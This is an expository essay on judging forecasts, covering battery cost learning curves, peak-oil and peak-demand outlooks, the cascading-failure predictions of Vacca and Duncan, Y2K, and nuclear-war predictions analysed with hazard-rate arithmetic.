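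*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) covered a longer period and looked at cells, the units that manufacturers assemble into packs. It traced 25 price series to their original sources, adjusted them for inflation, and estimated that the price per kWh had fallen by about 97% since lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. It put the learning rate between 1992 and 2016 at 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones.

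Cells also stored more energy for their weight and size, which matters in a phone or car. When Ziegler and Trancik counted this higher energy density as part of what buyers got, their estimate of the learning rate for all cells rose to 27%.

Nykvist and Nilsson found a learning rate of only 6% to 9%. They studied whole packs, which include casing, cooling and electronics, over just seven years. Their cost data were also too uncertain to use directly, so they calculated the rate from a smoothed trend. Counting only car batteries leaves out the decades of cell production for laptops and phones that carmakers benefited from.

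Earlier studies of cells had estimated learning rates between 14% and 30%. Ziegler and Trancik extended the price trends in the data behind those studies and found that cells would reach $75 per kWh between 2009 and 2027, depending on the data. A forecaster could therefore have used these studies to support almost any date in that range for when electric cars would become affordable.

### Experts and trend lines

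Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether simple trends, which did well for batteries, also beat expert forecasts across six energy technologies. They checked cost ranges from past expert surveys and forecasts from two kinds of model against the costs observed in 2019. One model used Wright's law, and the other used a generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The models' ranges included the true cost more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

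The experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did, although their past forecasts gave little reason for greater certainty. Social pressure may explain some of their caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast.

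Experts are still useful where there is no trend to extend. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, they are often the only source of information on a new technology. The models assume that the past rate of change is the best guide to the future rate. Six technologies and a single outcome year are also a small sample.

The best-documented forecasting failure concerns solar panels. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large models that climate researchers use. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but actual costs fell by 15% a year. Way and colleagues instead used trend methods that researchers had backtested, by forecasting from an earlier year's data and comparing the result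 with what followed. With these methods, they calculated that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars, even before counting climate benefits.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect from trend forecasts, using data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year's change is a constant trend plus a random shock. In the simplest version, where shocks in different years are independent, the variance of a forecast *τ* years ahead is

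*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of past years used to estimate the trend. The first term reflects future shocks, and the second reflects possible error in the estimated trend.

Suppose costs have fallen by 13% a year for 25 years, with yearly shocks of about 10%. The central forecast for ten years from now is a quarter of today's cost, but the 95% range runs from about 12% to 52% of today's cost. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that batteries will get much cheaper, but not about the year they will reach a given price.

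In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with a trend over time and found that the two methods' errors were highly correlated. Wright's law should in principle do better because it uses information about production, but both methods give the same forecast if production grows at a steady rate. They differ mainly when production speeds up or slows down, and a forecaster who relies on Wright's law then has to predict production as well.

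### How a learning curve can stall

Raw materials can set a floor under costs. Suppose that $40 of a $100 battery pack is metal whose price never falls, and that the cost of everything else falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. After three doublings the pack costs $71, whereas applying Wright's law to the whole pack gives $51.

The price of coal limits how cheap coal power can become. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* traces the cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Power plants became cheaper to build until about 1970, then more expensive for two decades. The price of coal fluctuated without a clear trend, which kept the total cost from falling further.

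Rising material prices can also reverse a decline in costs. The price of lithium rose about tenfold between late 2020 and late 2022, and the average battery pack price in BloombergNEF's survey rose by 7% in 2022, the first increase since the survey began. High lithium prices then led to new mines, as high oil prices had led to new oil supply, and batteries became cheaper again. In 2021 a shortage of polysilicon similarly raised the price of solar panels.

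Studies of learning rates also favor successful technologies, because researchers need long price series, and these end when a product fails. In the early 1990s sodium-sulfur batteries were a serious candidate for electric cars, and Ford built a small fleet of vans that used them. It abandoned them after two caught fire. Anyone who now calculates learning rates for car batteries will study lithium-ion, but in 1990 nobody could know that it would succeed. Technologies that survive can also become more expensive, as American nuclear reactors did even as companies gained experience building them.

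Backtests on surviving technologies probably make trends look more reliable than they are for new ones. This matters less for lithium-ion batteries today, which have more than thirty years of data and a huge market, but it would have mattered a great deal for a forecast made in 1990.

### From peak oil to peak demand

New oil supply proved the near-term peak-oil forecasts wrong before cheap batteries had much effect on demand. At the end of 2015 there were about 1.3 million plug-in cars in the world. If each saved 1,000 liters of fuel a year, together they saved about 22,000 barrels a day. American tight oil output grew by more than 3 million barrels a day between 2010 and 2015.

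Batteries matter for the longer-term claim that economies would always depend on oil for transport. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up about a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025, but only about one in twenty cars on the road, because people keep cars for many years. Trucks are harder to electrify, aircraft are harder still, and the chemical industry uses oil as a raw material. Still, discussions about the end of growth in oil use are now mostly about peak demand, where oil use peaks because buyers want less of it.

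In 2023 the IEA predicted for the first time that oil demand would peak within the decade. According to The Edge Singapore, its main scenario had oil use reaching 102 million barrels a day by the late 2020s and falling to 97 million by mid-century. In 2025 the agency brought back an older scenario in which demand keeps growing until 2050. Its November 2026 outlook added another scenario, in which governments respond to the Hormuz crisis by moving away from oil faster.

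According to Carbon Brief's article on the 2026 outlook, the Stated Policies Scenario includes firmly developed policies even if they are not yet in force, while the Current Policies Scenario includes only those already in force or in law. A third scenario works backward from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100. Despite the war, the main scenarios changed little from 2025.

| Outlook | Assumption | Oil use, million barrels a day |
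|---|---|---|
| IEA 2026, Stated Policies | Firmly developed policies take effect | Peak by 2030; just over 101 in 2035 |
| IEA 2026, Additional Response | Governments speed up electrification and efficiency | 97 in 2035; 85 in 2050 |
| IEA 2025, Current Policies | Only existing policies continue | 113 in 2050 |
| OPEC 2025 | OPEC's own view of likely policy | About 123 in 2050 |
| EIA 2023, reference case | Current laws continue | Still growing in 2050 |

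The 2026 figures for 2035 and 2050 come from The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, and the 2030 peak comes from Blum. OPEC has since raised its forecast for 2050, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026). OPEC argued that governments now care more about energy security and affordability, and therefore about investment in oil and gas. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, also cites energy security, but he expects importing countries to replace foreign oil with electricity they can generate at home. Both responses are plausible, and a country with its own oil will probably choose differently from one without.

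Both organizations also face pressures unrelated to evidence. OPEC's members sell oil, and the IEA gets 14% of its budget from the United States. In July 2025, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the IEA's modeling of peak demand "total nonsense" and threatened to withdraw support from the agency. The IEA denied that this pressure was why it brought back the Current Policies Scenario, and said that the future had become more uncertain, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025).

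Critics disagree about which scenario should be the baseline. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, from NCEA, a group skeptical of a rapid move away from oil, welcomes the change and says that earlier outlooks relied on "aspirations or promises". IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* replies that wind and solar power grew faster than earlier versions of the Stated Policies Scenario implied. Governments do abandon some plans, but the Current Policies Scenario assumes that they abandon all of them.

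The assumptions about electric cars have already changed. The IEA's 2024 outlook projected that nearly half of new cars would be electric by 2030 under stated policies. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, the 2025 edition projected that the share would pass 50% by 2035, but would level off at about 40% under current policies.

A simple calculation shows how much the date of the peak depends on such assumptions. Suppose that oil use for everything else grows by *g* million barrels a day each year, and that electric vehicles displace *E* million barrels a day now, an amount that grows at a rate *r*. Total oil use peaks when the yearly increase in displacement equals *g*, which happens after

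*t* = ln(*g*/*rE*) / *r*

years. IISD reports that in the 2025 Stated Policies Scenario the electric fleet grows sixfold by 2035 and then saves more than 10 million barrels a day. That implies an *E* of about 1.7. If *g* is 1 and displacement grows sixfold in ten years, the peak comes in about seven years. If it grows only threefold, the peak comes in about fifteen. Hubbert's successors had the same difficulty with growth rates.

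None of these organizations attached a probability to its path, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The IEA presents its paths as scenarios, though news reports often call them predictions. A forecast of peak demand by 2030 has one advantage over a forecast of "running out," in that its deadline is only a few years away.

The war may make even that forecast hard to judge. Oil use fell in 2026 because supply was short, so if it never returns to its 2025 level, people who expected supply to peak and people who expected demand to peak could both claim to have been right. Prices would help to show which group was right. If oil use keeps falling while oil stays cheap, buyers have found something they prefer, but if the price climbs as use falls, producers probably can't supply what buyers still want.

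## Predicted breakdowns of infrastructure, and warnings that prevent what they predict

A country with plenty of fuel can still lose its electricity, because power stations, lines, computers and repair crews all have to work at once. From the late 1960s, while others worried about running out of oil, some engineers warned that such systems were becoming too complicated to control and that the failure of one would make the others fail.

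### How failures cascade

In a cascading failure, one part breaks and its load shifts to other parts, which then fail too. Suppose ten power lines share a load equally, each running at 80% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 89% and the grid keeps working. If all ten had been running at 95%, the remaining nine would have to carry 106%, and automatic switches would disconnect them to prevent overheating, leaving no lines in service.

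More generally, if each failure causes *R* others on average, a single fault leads to an expected total of

1/(1 − *R*)

failures, as long as *R* is below 1. That is two failures when *R* is 0.5, ten at 0.9 and fifty at 0.98. If *R* is above 1, the cascade can continue until something stops it or there is nothing left to fail.

Links between systems raise *R* and slow repair. A blackout stops fuel pumps and traffic lights, as well as telephone masts once their batteries run down. Repair crews need all three. If failures multiply faster than crews can fix them, the damage keeps growing. This logic is sound, but it doesn't show that real systems stay in that condition for long.

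### Vacca's dark age

The Italian engineer Roberto Vacca gave dates for such a breakdown in *The Coming Dark Age* (1971). He thought that several systems might stop at once by chance and start a process that would paralyze the most developed societies, though a crisis in only one system could not bring a great city to a halt. He expected that as many as half of the roughly 900 million people in those countries could die. He predicted that the dark age would begin between 1985 and 1995 and last about a century.

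His example was set in New York in January. Traffic jams on the roads and railways keep air traffic controllers from relieving their colleagues, and an exhausted controller lets two airliners collide. The wreckage cuts a high-voltage line, the overload spreads, and seven states lose power for days. Snowplows and fire engines can't get past abandoned cars. Millions die of cold, hunger and violence within two weeks, and then plague kills half the survivors.

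A sequence like this is much less likely than any single step in it. If it had only six steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, it would be completed once in 64 times. Vacca could reply that he never insisted on this exact sequence and that many others lead to the same result, but they all require emergency services to fail for weeks, and he gave no estimate of how often that happens.

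He had better evidence that power grids were under strain. In November 1965 a wrongly set switch near Niagara Falls disconnected a line, and the resulting cascade blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. American regulators counted 179 breakdowns between June 1967 and June 1969 that were serious enough to analyze individually. They also expected demand for power to quadruple between 1970 and 1990.

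Demand only about doubled, which gave utilities more time to build. Vacca had written that a recession might delay the crisis until the next boom. Kirkus Reviews found this contradictory in 1973, since companies short of money cut back on maintenance, which makes breakdowns more likely. The booms of the 1980s and 1990s did not bring a dark age.

Vacca admitted his error when he republished the book online in 2000 with notes on each chapter. He called his country-by-country predictions, which had Swedish officials governing New York by 2000, "flights of fantasy". A review also titled *The Coming Dark Age* had treated the New York passages as real predictions and found a "chilling realism" in them.

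Vacca concluded that he had made "the grievous mistake (for a futurist) to be too definite". In 2000 he wrote that the risk still existed but gave no new date, so nobody can check the later claim.

### Duncan's Olduvai theory

Richard Duncan, an American engineer, expected industrial civilization to end by about 2030, with the electricity grid failing first. He thought people would return to a Stone Age way of life, so he named his theory after Olduvai Gorge, a site in Tanzania famous for its remains from that period. He first presented the theory in 1989 and later admitted that he had no data to support it at the time.

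Duncan (2001) later supplied the data in *World Energy Production, Population Growth, and the Road to the Olduvai Gorge*, where he divided the world's energy production by its population. Production per person peaked in 1979 at the equivalent of 11.15 barrels of oil, then declined by 0.33% a year until 1999. He expected it to fall twice as fast until 2012, then by 5.44% a year as permanent blackouts spread. By 2030 it would return to its 1930 level of 3.32 barrels, which in this version marks the end of industrial civilization.

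Twenty years of slow decline can't show that a steep one will follow. More careful energy use after the oil shocks of the 1970s also explains the decline. Duncan treated energy use per person as a measure of the standard of living, but the two can move in opposite directions. He calculated that American energy use per person fell by 4.1% between 2000 and 2007, while real income per person rose.

Richard Duncan argued that the blackouts he predicted would be permanent because the world could not afford to maintain its grids. In *The Olduvai Theory* (2005) he cited an IEA estimate that energy supply would need $15.3 trillion of investment by 2030, and concluded that indebted countries could never raise so much. That is about $570 billion a year over 27 years, or less than 2% of world output at the time. By 2025 the world was investing more than $3 trillion a year in energy.

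Duncan kept revising the theory under the same title. The 2005 version brought the start of the steep decline forward to about 2008, and Duncan (2007) gave a range of 2008 to 2012. Duncan (2009) conceded that world energy use per person had risen by 9.7% between 2000 and 2007, mainly because of China, India and Brazil. He recast the theory as a forecast that living standards everywhere would converge on the 1930 world average. Duncan (2013) still expected that level by 2030.

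Duncan's forecast runs to 2030, but energy use per person is already far above his curve. World energy supply reached 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. For 8.2 billion people, that is equivalent to about 12.7 barrels of oil each, compared with about 4.4 on Duncan's 2001 curve. The newer figure includes wind and solar power, which he left out, but they are far too small to explain the gap. Energy use per person would have to fall by nearly a quarter every year to reach his 2030 level. Electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy*.

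### Why large blackouts have ended

Vacca noted in 2000 that Europe had never had a large blackout. Three years later, almost all of Italy lost power, a few weeks after a blackout that affected some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In both cases, engineers restored most of the power within about a day.

Shortly after 12:30 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Power plants disconnected to avoid damage, and because some of them had been holding the voltage down, it rose further and more plants disconnected. Within seconds the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal had collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without power. Several people died, including a family in Galicia poisoned by fumes from a generator.

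The failure stopped near the French border because automatic switches cut the lines to the rest of Europe. Operators then restarted hydroelectric plants that can run without outside power, brought in electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected one area at a time. Portugal had its grid back soon after midnight and Spain by about four in the morning. Spain's regulator later changed its rules so that wind and solar plants could help control voltage.

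Spare capacity helps with some faults more than others. Charles Concordia, a grid stability expert at General Electric whose advice Vacca summarized, wanted utilities to build extra capacity, run their equipment below its limits and, in an emergency, cut off some customers to save the rest. This advice works when power is short. In Spain in 2025, the problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage, so the automatic cuts could not save the grid.

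The switches that spread a cascade also make it easier to recover from, because they disconnect equipment before it burns out. But when the grid failed in 1965, some large generators were out of action for months because the pumps that oiled their bearings lost power. Regulators recommended separate emergency power supplies for such pumps. Recovery takes much longer when equipment is wrecked. After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, some residents waited almost a year for power.

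Recovery also takes money. Cuba's national grid collapsed five times between October 2024 and September 2025. Engineers restarted it within days, but long daily cuts continued because the country lacked fuel and spare parts. Vacca expected the richest and most complex societies to break down first and poorer ones to suffer less. Complexity does make large cascading failures possible, but rich countries have so far been able to pay for repairs.

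### The Year 2000 problem

Engineers normally have to repair a grid after it fails, but they knew the date of the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, years in advance. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was very expensive, and they expected companies to replace the programs long before the century ended, as a US Senate committee explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Many of the programs were still running in the 1990s. A program that subtracts 99 from 00 to find the length of a loan gets −99 years instead of one, and may then stop or send out wrong bills.

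Programmers could rewrite every date with a four-digit year. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two-digit years and added a rule for reading them, such as 00 to 49 meaning 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 meaning 1950 to 1999. Either way, they first had to find the dates in millions of lines of code. They also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside pumps, valves and medical devices, which were hard to inspect and often impossible to reprogram.

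People feared that computer failures would cascade. A company could fix its own computers and still have to close if its suppliers, bank or power company had not fixed theirs. The economist Edward Yardeni relied on this argument when he put the chance of a serious recession at 70%. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes a June 1998 statement by Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

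The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on preparations, according to the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Estimates for the whole world ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Some of this money bought equipment that companies would have needed soon anyway.

Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare payments were late, a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, and Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage. The committee thought the full number would never be known, because companies had no reason to publicize their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. Bennett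 attributed some of the silence to embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Some faults did harm without shutting systems down. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

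### Did repair prevent a disaster?

Places that made few repairs should have fared worse than others if repairs prevented a disaster, and about as well as others if forecasters had overstated the danger.

The comparison between countries favors the second explanation. According to the Senate committee, most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, yet they had no serious disruption either. The committee called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". The pattern was similar across sectors. Banks and brokers had repaired their systems under close supervision. Small chemical producers had no such regulator, and many small American firms planned to fix things only if they broke, but neither group had a wave of failures.

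But low spending did not always mean little repair. Countries that started late could use diagnostic tools and experience the Americans had already paid for, and multinational companies fixed their own foreign plants. Some organizations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation, which was easier where less of the work depended on computers. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computers, so it had more to repair.

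A rough calculation shows how much these complications matter. Suppose each of the three low-spending countries had a 50% chance of serious disruption if the danger was real, and a 2% chance if it was overstated. If the countries' risks were independent, the probability that all three would escape is 12.5% if the danger was real and 94% if it was overstated, so their escape favors overstatement by more than seven to one. Nobody measured how much late repairs and manual operation reduced the risk from a real danger, but if they cut it to 20%, the ratio would be less than two to one.

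Embedded chips provide clearer evidence. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, analysts predicted a rate of 0.001%, which lowered the expected failures in a million chips from at least 20,000 to 10. Repair can't explain this difference, because the chips had always been far less vulnerable than people thought. In software, by contrast, testers found real errors in important programs, and programs left alone did go wrong.

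On January 1, 2020, New York's parking meters stopped accepting cards because nobody had updated their software to work past the end of 2019. Crews had to reset thousands of meters one by one, but drivers could still pay with coins or a phone. This was a small example of an unrepaired date fault, and it is too limited to establish what would happen if many systems more important than parking meters failed on the same day.

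The comparison is therefore evidence against the forecast that late starters would suffer long breakdowns. It cannot show what would have happened without any repairs, because every country benefited from some. It also cannot show whether $100 billion was the right amount to spend. American output was then about $9.6 trillion a year, so a recession that cut it by 5%, as Yardeni thought possible, would have cost about $480 billion in a year. Considering only that loss, the spending was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a recession by at least 21 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if the value of the new equipment or of avoiding smaller failures were included.

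The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but it was not neutral, because it had spent two years urging people to prepare. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) was not neutral either. It described its own work as part of a "uniquely successful experience in international cooperation".

### When to credit a self-defeating warning

A self-defeating warning is a forecast that leads people to prevent what it predicts. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. The Senate committee feared in 1999 that if people lost faith in their banks, they could throw the economy into turmoil "even without major Y2K disruptions".

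Anyone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster should be able to show that people acted because of the warning, that their actions addressed the cause of the danger, and that comparable places where people did not act fared worse.

After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, federal regulators advised power companies to protect their plants against cold. The utility in El Paso did so, but many companies on the state's main grid did too little. When a worse freeze came in February 2021, more than four million homes in Texas lost power and the state counted 246 deaths. In El Paso, only a few thousand customers lost power briefly. The comparison isn't perfect, because El Paso had milder weather and belongs to a different grid, from which it could import electricity. But the lack of protection clearly contributed to the blackouts, since frozen equipment was a main reason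 the other plants stopped.

| Claim | People acted because of the warning | The action reached the cause | Unprotected cases fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting plants from cold prevented blackouts in El Paso | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some differences in weather and grid |
| Y2K repairs prevented many computer errors | Yes | Yes | Yes, in scattered cases |
| Y2K repairs prevented a general breakdown | Yes | Partly | No clear sign of it |
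| Vacca's book prevented a dark age | No | – | No |
| Duncan's articles prevented permanent blackouts | No sign of it | – | No |

The Y2K warnings easily pass the first test. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem, in December 1998, and the American official in charge of preparations thought half the delegates weren't sure why they had come. By the second meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of the more than 170 countries present had started a serious national effort. Vacca, by contrast, wrote in 2000 that his message "has not been received and understood". Utilities had improved their grids, but they began after the 1965 blackout, years before his book appeared.

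Without such tests, the claim that a warning prevented the disaster can excuse any failed forecast. The forecaster gets credit whether or not the disaster comes, so neither outcome is evidence that the forecast was sound. Defenders can nearly always cite some action taken in response, because a prominent warning usually leads to at least a committee or a new standard. Supporters of the failed peak-oil dates could cite fuel-economy rules, for example, even though oil output rose far above the predicted peak. Arms-control treaties are harder to judge as a response to warnings of nuclear war, because no one can observe what would have happened without them.

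Forecasters can leave less room for the excuse that their warning prevented the disaster by giving one probability if people act and another if nobody does. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is a 90% chance they will act. The overall probability is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. A forecaster who announces 60% without stating the condition has left out the response the warning is meant to produce. Yardeni knew in 1998 that companies and governments were already spending heavily on repairs, so his 70% should have allowed for those repairs.

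## How nuclear war came to be called almost certain, and what decades without it show

Most of the famous predictions of nuclear war were conditional. The forecasters thought war would come unless governments disarmed or managed their weapons differently, and they hoped to be wrong. Later readers have often repeated the predictions without the condition, which makes them sound bolder and easier to refute than they were.

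### The predictions and their conditions

In "The Future of Mankind", an essay that UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilization would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Don’t Matter* (Mueller, 2018) quotes the passage in full.

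None of the three had happened by the end of 2000. Russell didn't say how likely each was, so the passage gives no probability of war. He did rule out a world in which rival armed states carried on as before, which is what happened over the next fifty years. His exception for unforeseeable events doesn't help him much. UnHerd questions whether it was really unforeseeable in 1950 that people might muddle through.

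He had been less gloomy in 1945, when he told the House of Lords that there would probably be no great war within ten years, and he was right. But in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) he wrote that "unless something very radical is done, scientific man is a doomed species". In *The Last Essay*, from 1967, he thought there would be room for hope if peace lasted another ten years. The great powers have avoided war with each other in the almost sixty years since.

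Diplomats and historians made similar claims. In 1945 the American ambassador Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1950 the historian Arnold Toynbee argued that wars had been growing in intensity and that the Second World War was not the climax. Mueller describes a popular belief of the time that a third world war would come about twenty years after the second, based only on the interval of about twenty years between the first two.

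C. P. Snow's "certainty" of 1960 had a condition too. He thought an agreement to restrict nuclear arms was risky, but said that if there was no agreement on weapons tests and the arms race accelerated, bombs would go off "within, at the most, ten years". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop all tests except those underground, so a defender of the forecast can say that its condition was not met. But the arms race went on. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from about 20,000 warheads in 1960 to about 38,000 in 1970, yet no bomb went off in war or by accident.

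Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, wrote in the same year that without "more serious and sober thought" about strategy, the world would not reach 2000 without a cataclysm, "and maybe not even the year 1965". Nobody can grade this forecast, because Kahn did not say how much thought would be enough. His job was to supply that thought, so he could also take some credit for the absence of a cataclysm.

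In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist and a founder of the realist school of international relations, said unconditionally that a third world war was coming: "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." The quotation is second-hand, since Mueller takes it from a book that Francis Boyle published in 1985, five years after Morgenthau died.

The easiest of these claims to test is the 1974 forecast of a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years, because it gives a rate. It comes from a scientist quoted in John McPhee's book on the danger of homemade bombs. If explosions happened every five years on average, the chance of none in the 52 years since would be about 3 in 100,000.

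Readers could easily mistake some warnings for forecasts. In the late 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter described a "world of persistent danger" in which deterring general war would be "hard at best". At the end of the Cold War he said he had never thought such a war imminent and that its likelihood was "never very large". Mueller remarks that Wohlstetter had neglected to say so at the time.

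### Polls and the Doomsday Clock

Before 1963, American pollsters regularly asked whether people expected another world war, and large shares of the public expected one within 25 years. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers signed some agreements, the fear subsided, and pollsters largely stopped asking. Mueller tracks the same pattern in an index of American magazines, which listed more than 400 articles a year on nuclear subjects from 1961 to 1963, about 120 in 1967, an average of 71 a year in the mid-1970s and 665 in 1983. Yet the Soviet Union and the United States together had many more warheads in the mid-1970s than in the early 1960s, so fear followed political tension more closely than the number of weapons.

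*Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) reports that in the 1980s, 44% of students surveyed at the University of New Hampshire put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more. A 50% chance over the dozen or so years that remained works out to about 5% a year. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50%. For someone with fifty years left to live, that is about 1.4% a year.

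Yet few people acted as if they believed these numbers. Only 12% of the New Hampshire students reported any involvement in issues directly related to nuclear war. When researchers asked Americans why they hadn't named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. People who tell a pollster the chance is 50% may mean only that they don't know.

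The best-known symbol of the danger, the Doomsday Clock, has appeared on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* since 1947. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb helped found the magazine. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good on the page. A panel of experts now decides the setting, and in January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far.

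The clock's setting records how urgent the panel thinks action is. The *Bulletin* gives no date by which midnight might arrive and no way of converting minutes into odds, so the setting isn't a probability and nobody can give it a Brier score. Since 2007 the panel has also taken account of climate change and other threats, so midnight no longer stands for nuclear war alone. The farthest setting, 17 minutes in 1991, was twelve times as far from midnight as the 2026 setting, but the *Bulletin* has never claimed that the world became twelve times as dangerous. The clock stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis because the editors did not reset it during those two weeks.

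### How a small yearly risk adds up

Many of these predictions relied on the argument that a small risk adds up over time, which Russell put into words in 1961. American radar operators had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles. They had always discovered the error in time, but he saw no guarantee that they always would. He wrote that an unintended war was "not very probable" in any given month but "becomes almost a certainty" over the years of Cold War ahead.

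If the annual hazard is *p* and stays the same, the chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

| Annual hazard | Chance of war in 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
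| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A risk of 1% a year, which most people would ignore in daily life, makes war more likely than not within a century. Russell's two statements are consistent with each other. A risk of 0.9% a month would have made war 95% likely over the remaining 28 years of the Cold War.

The formula also works in reverse. A forecaster who gives a probability *P* of war within *T* years implies an annual hazard of

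*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

If the risk is the same every year, being 95% sure of war within ten years implies an annual chance of 1 − 0.05^(0.1), or about 26%. At that rate, there is an even chance of war within two years and four months. Snow's "certainty" was stronger still. Many people who found a ten-year prediction plausible would probably have balked at a one-in-four chance of nuclear war within a year, though the two claims are equivalent.

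Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, defends the long-run version of the argument. He thinks the yearly danger is probably nearer 1% than 0.0001%, and that any such risk leads to disaster if it continues long enough. People's ability to influence the risk doesn't change the arithmetic. Murder is also a human choice, but in a city with ten murders a year, someone will almost certainly be murdered in the next ten years.

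This holds only if the hazard doesn't shrink. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every twenty years, the chance that war ever happens is only about 25%. Rendall accepts the point, since he says that war is inevitable "barring major change" and that a strong enough international government could enforce disarmament. His claim is conditional, like the one in *The Limits to Growth* that growth would certainly stop if nothing changed. It may be true and still give no date. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of war doesn't reach one half for almost 700 years.

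### What 81 years without nuclear war show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 9, 1945. If the risk of nuclear use had been *p* in each of the 81 years since then, the chance of no use in all that time would be (1 − *p*)^81.

| Annual hazard | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 26% | About 3 in 100 billion |
| 10% | 0.0002 |
| 5% | 0.016 |
| 2% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.44 |
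| 0.1% | 0.92 |

These figures refute the boldest forecasts. If the risk had been a constant 10% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would have been one in 5,000. By the usual statistical standard, which rejects a hypothesis if it gave the evidence less than a 5% chance, the record rules out any constant risk above 3.6% a year.

The decades without nuclear war do little to distinguish between annual risks below that level. A stretch that long is about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% a year as if it is 1%. The stretch would have to last about 330 years for that ratio to reach twenty to one.

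Suppose that someone in 1945 thought the annual risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1%, which averages 3.7%. Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. After 81 years without nuclear use, the 10% risk has a probability of almost zero, the 1% risk about a third and the 0.1% risk about two thirds. The average falls to about 0.4% a year. This person should be a good deal less worried, mostly because the 10% risk has been almost ruled out, but a constant risk of 0.4% a year would still make war about as likely as not over 180 years.

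In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller lists the nuclear disasters that people have feared, observes that none has happened, and concludes: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." This is a fair criticism of Snow and Morgenthau. But if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a roughly even chance of reaching 2026 without one. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore consistent with a risk that most people would think intolerable.

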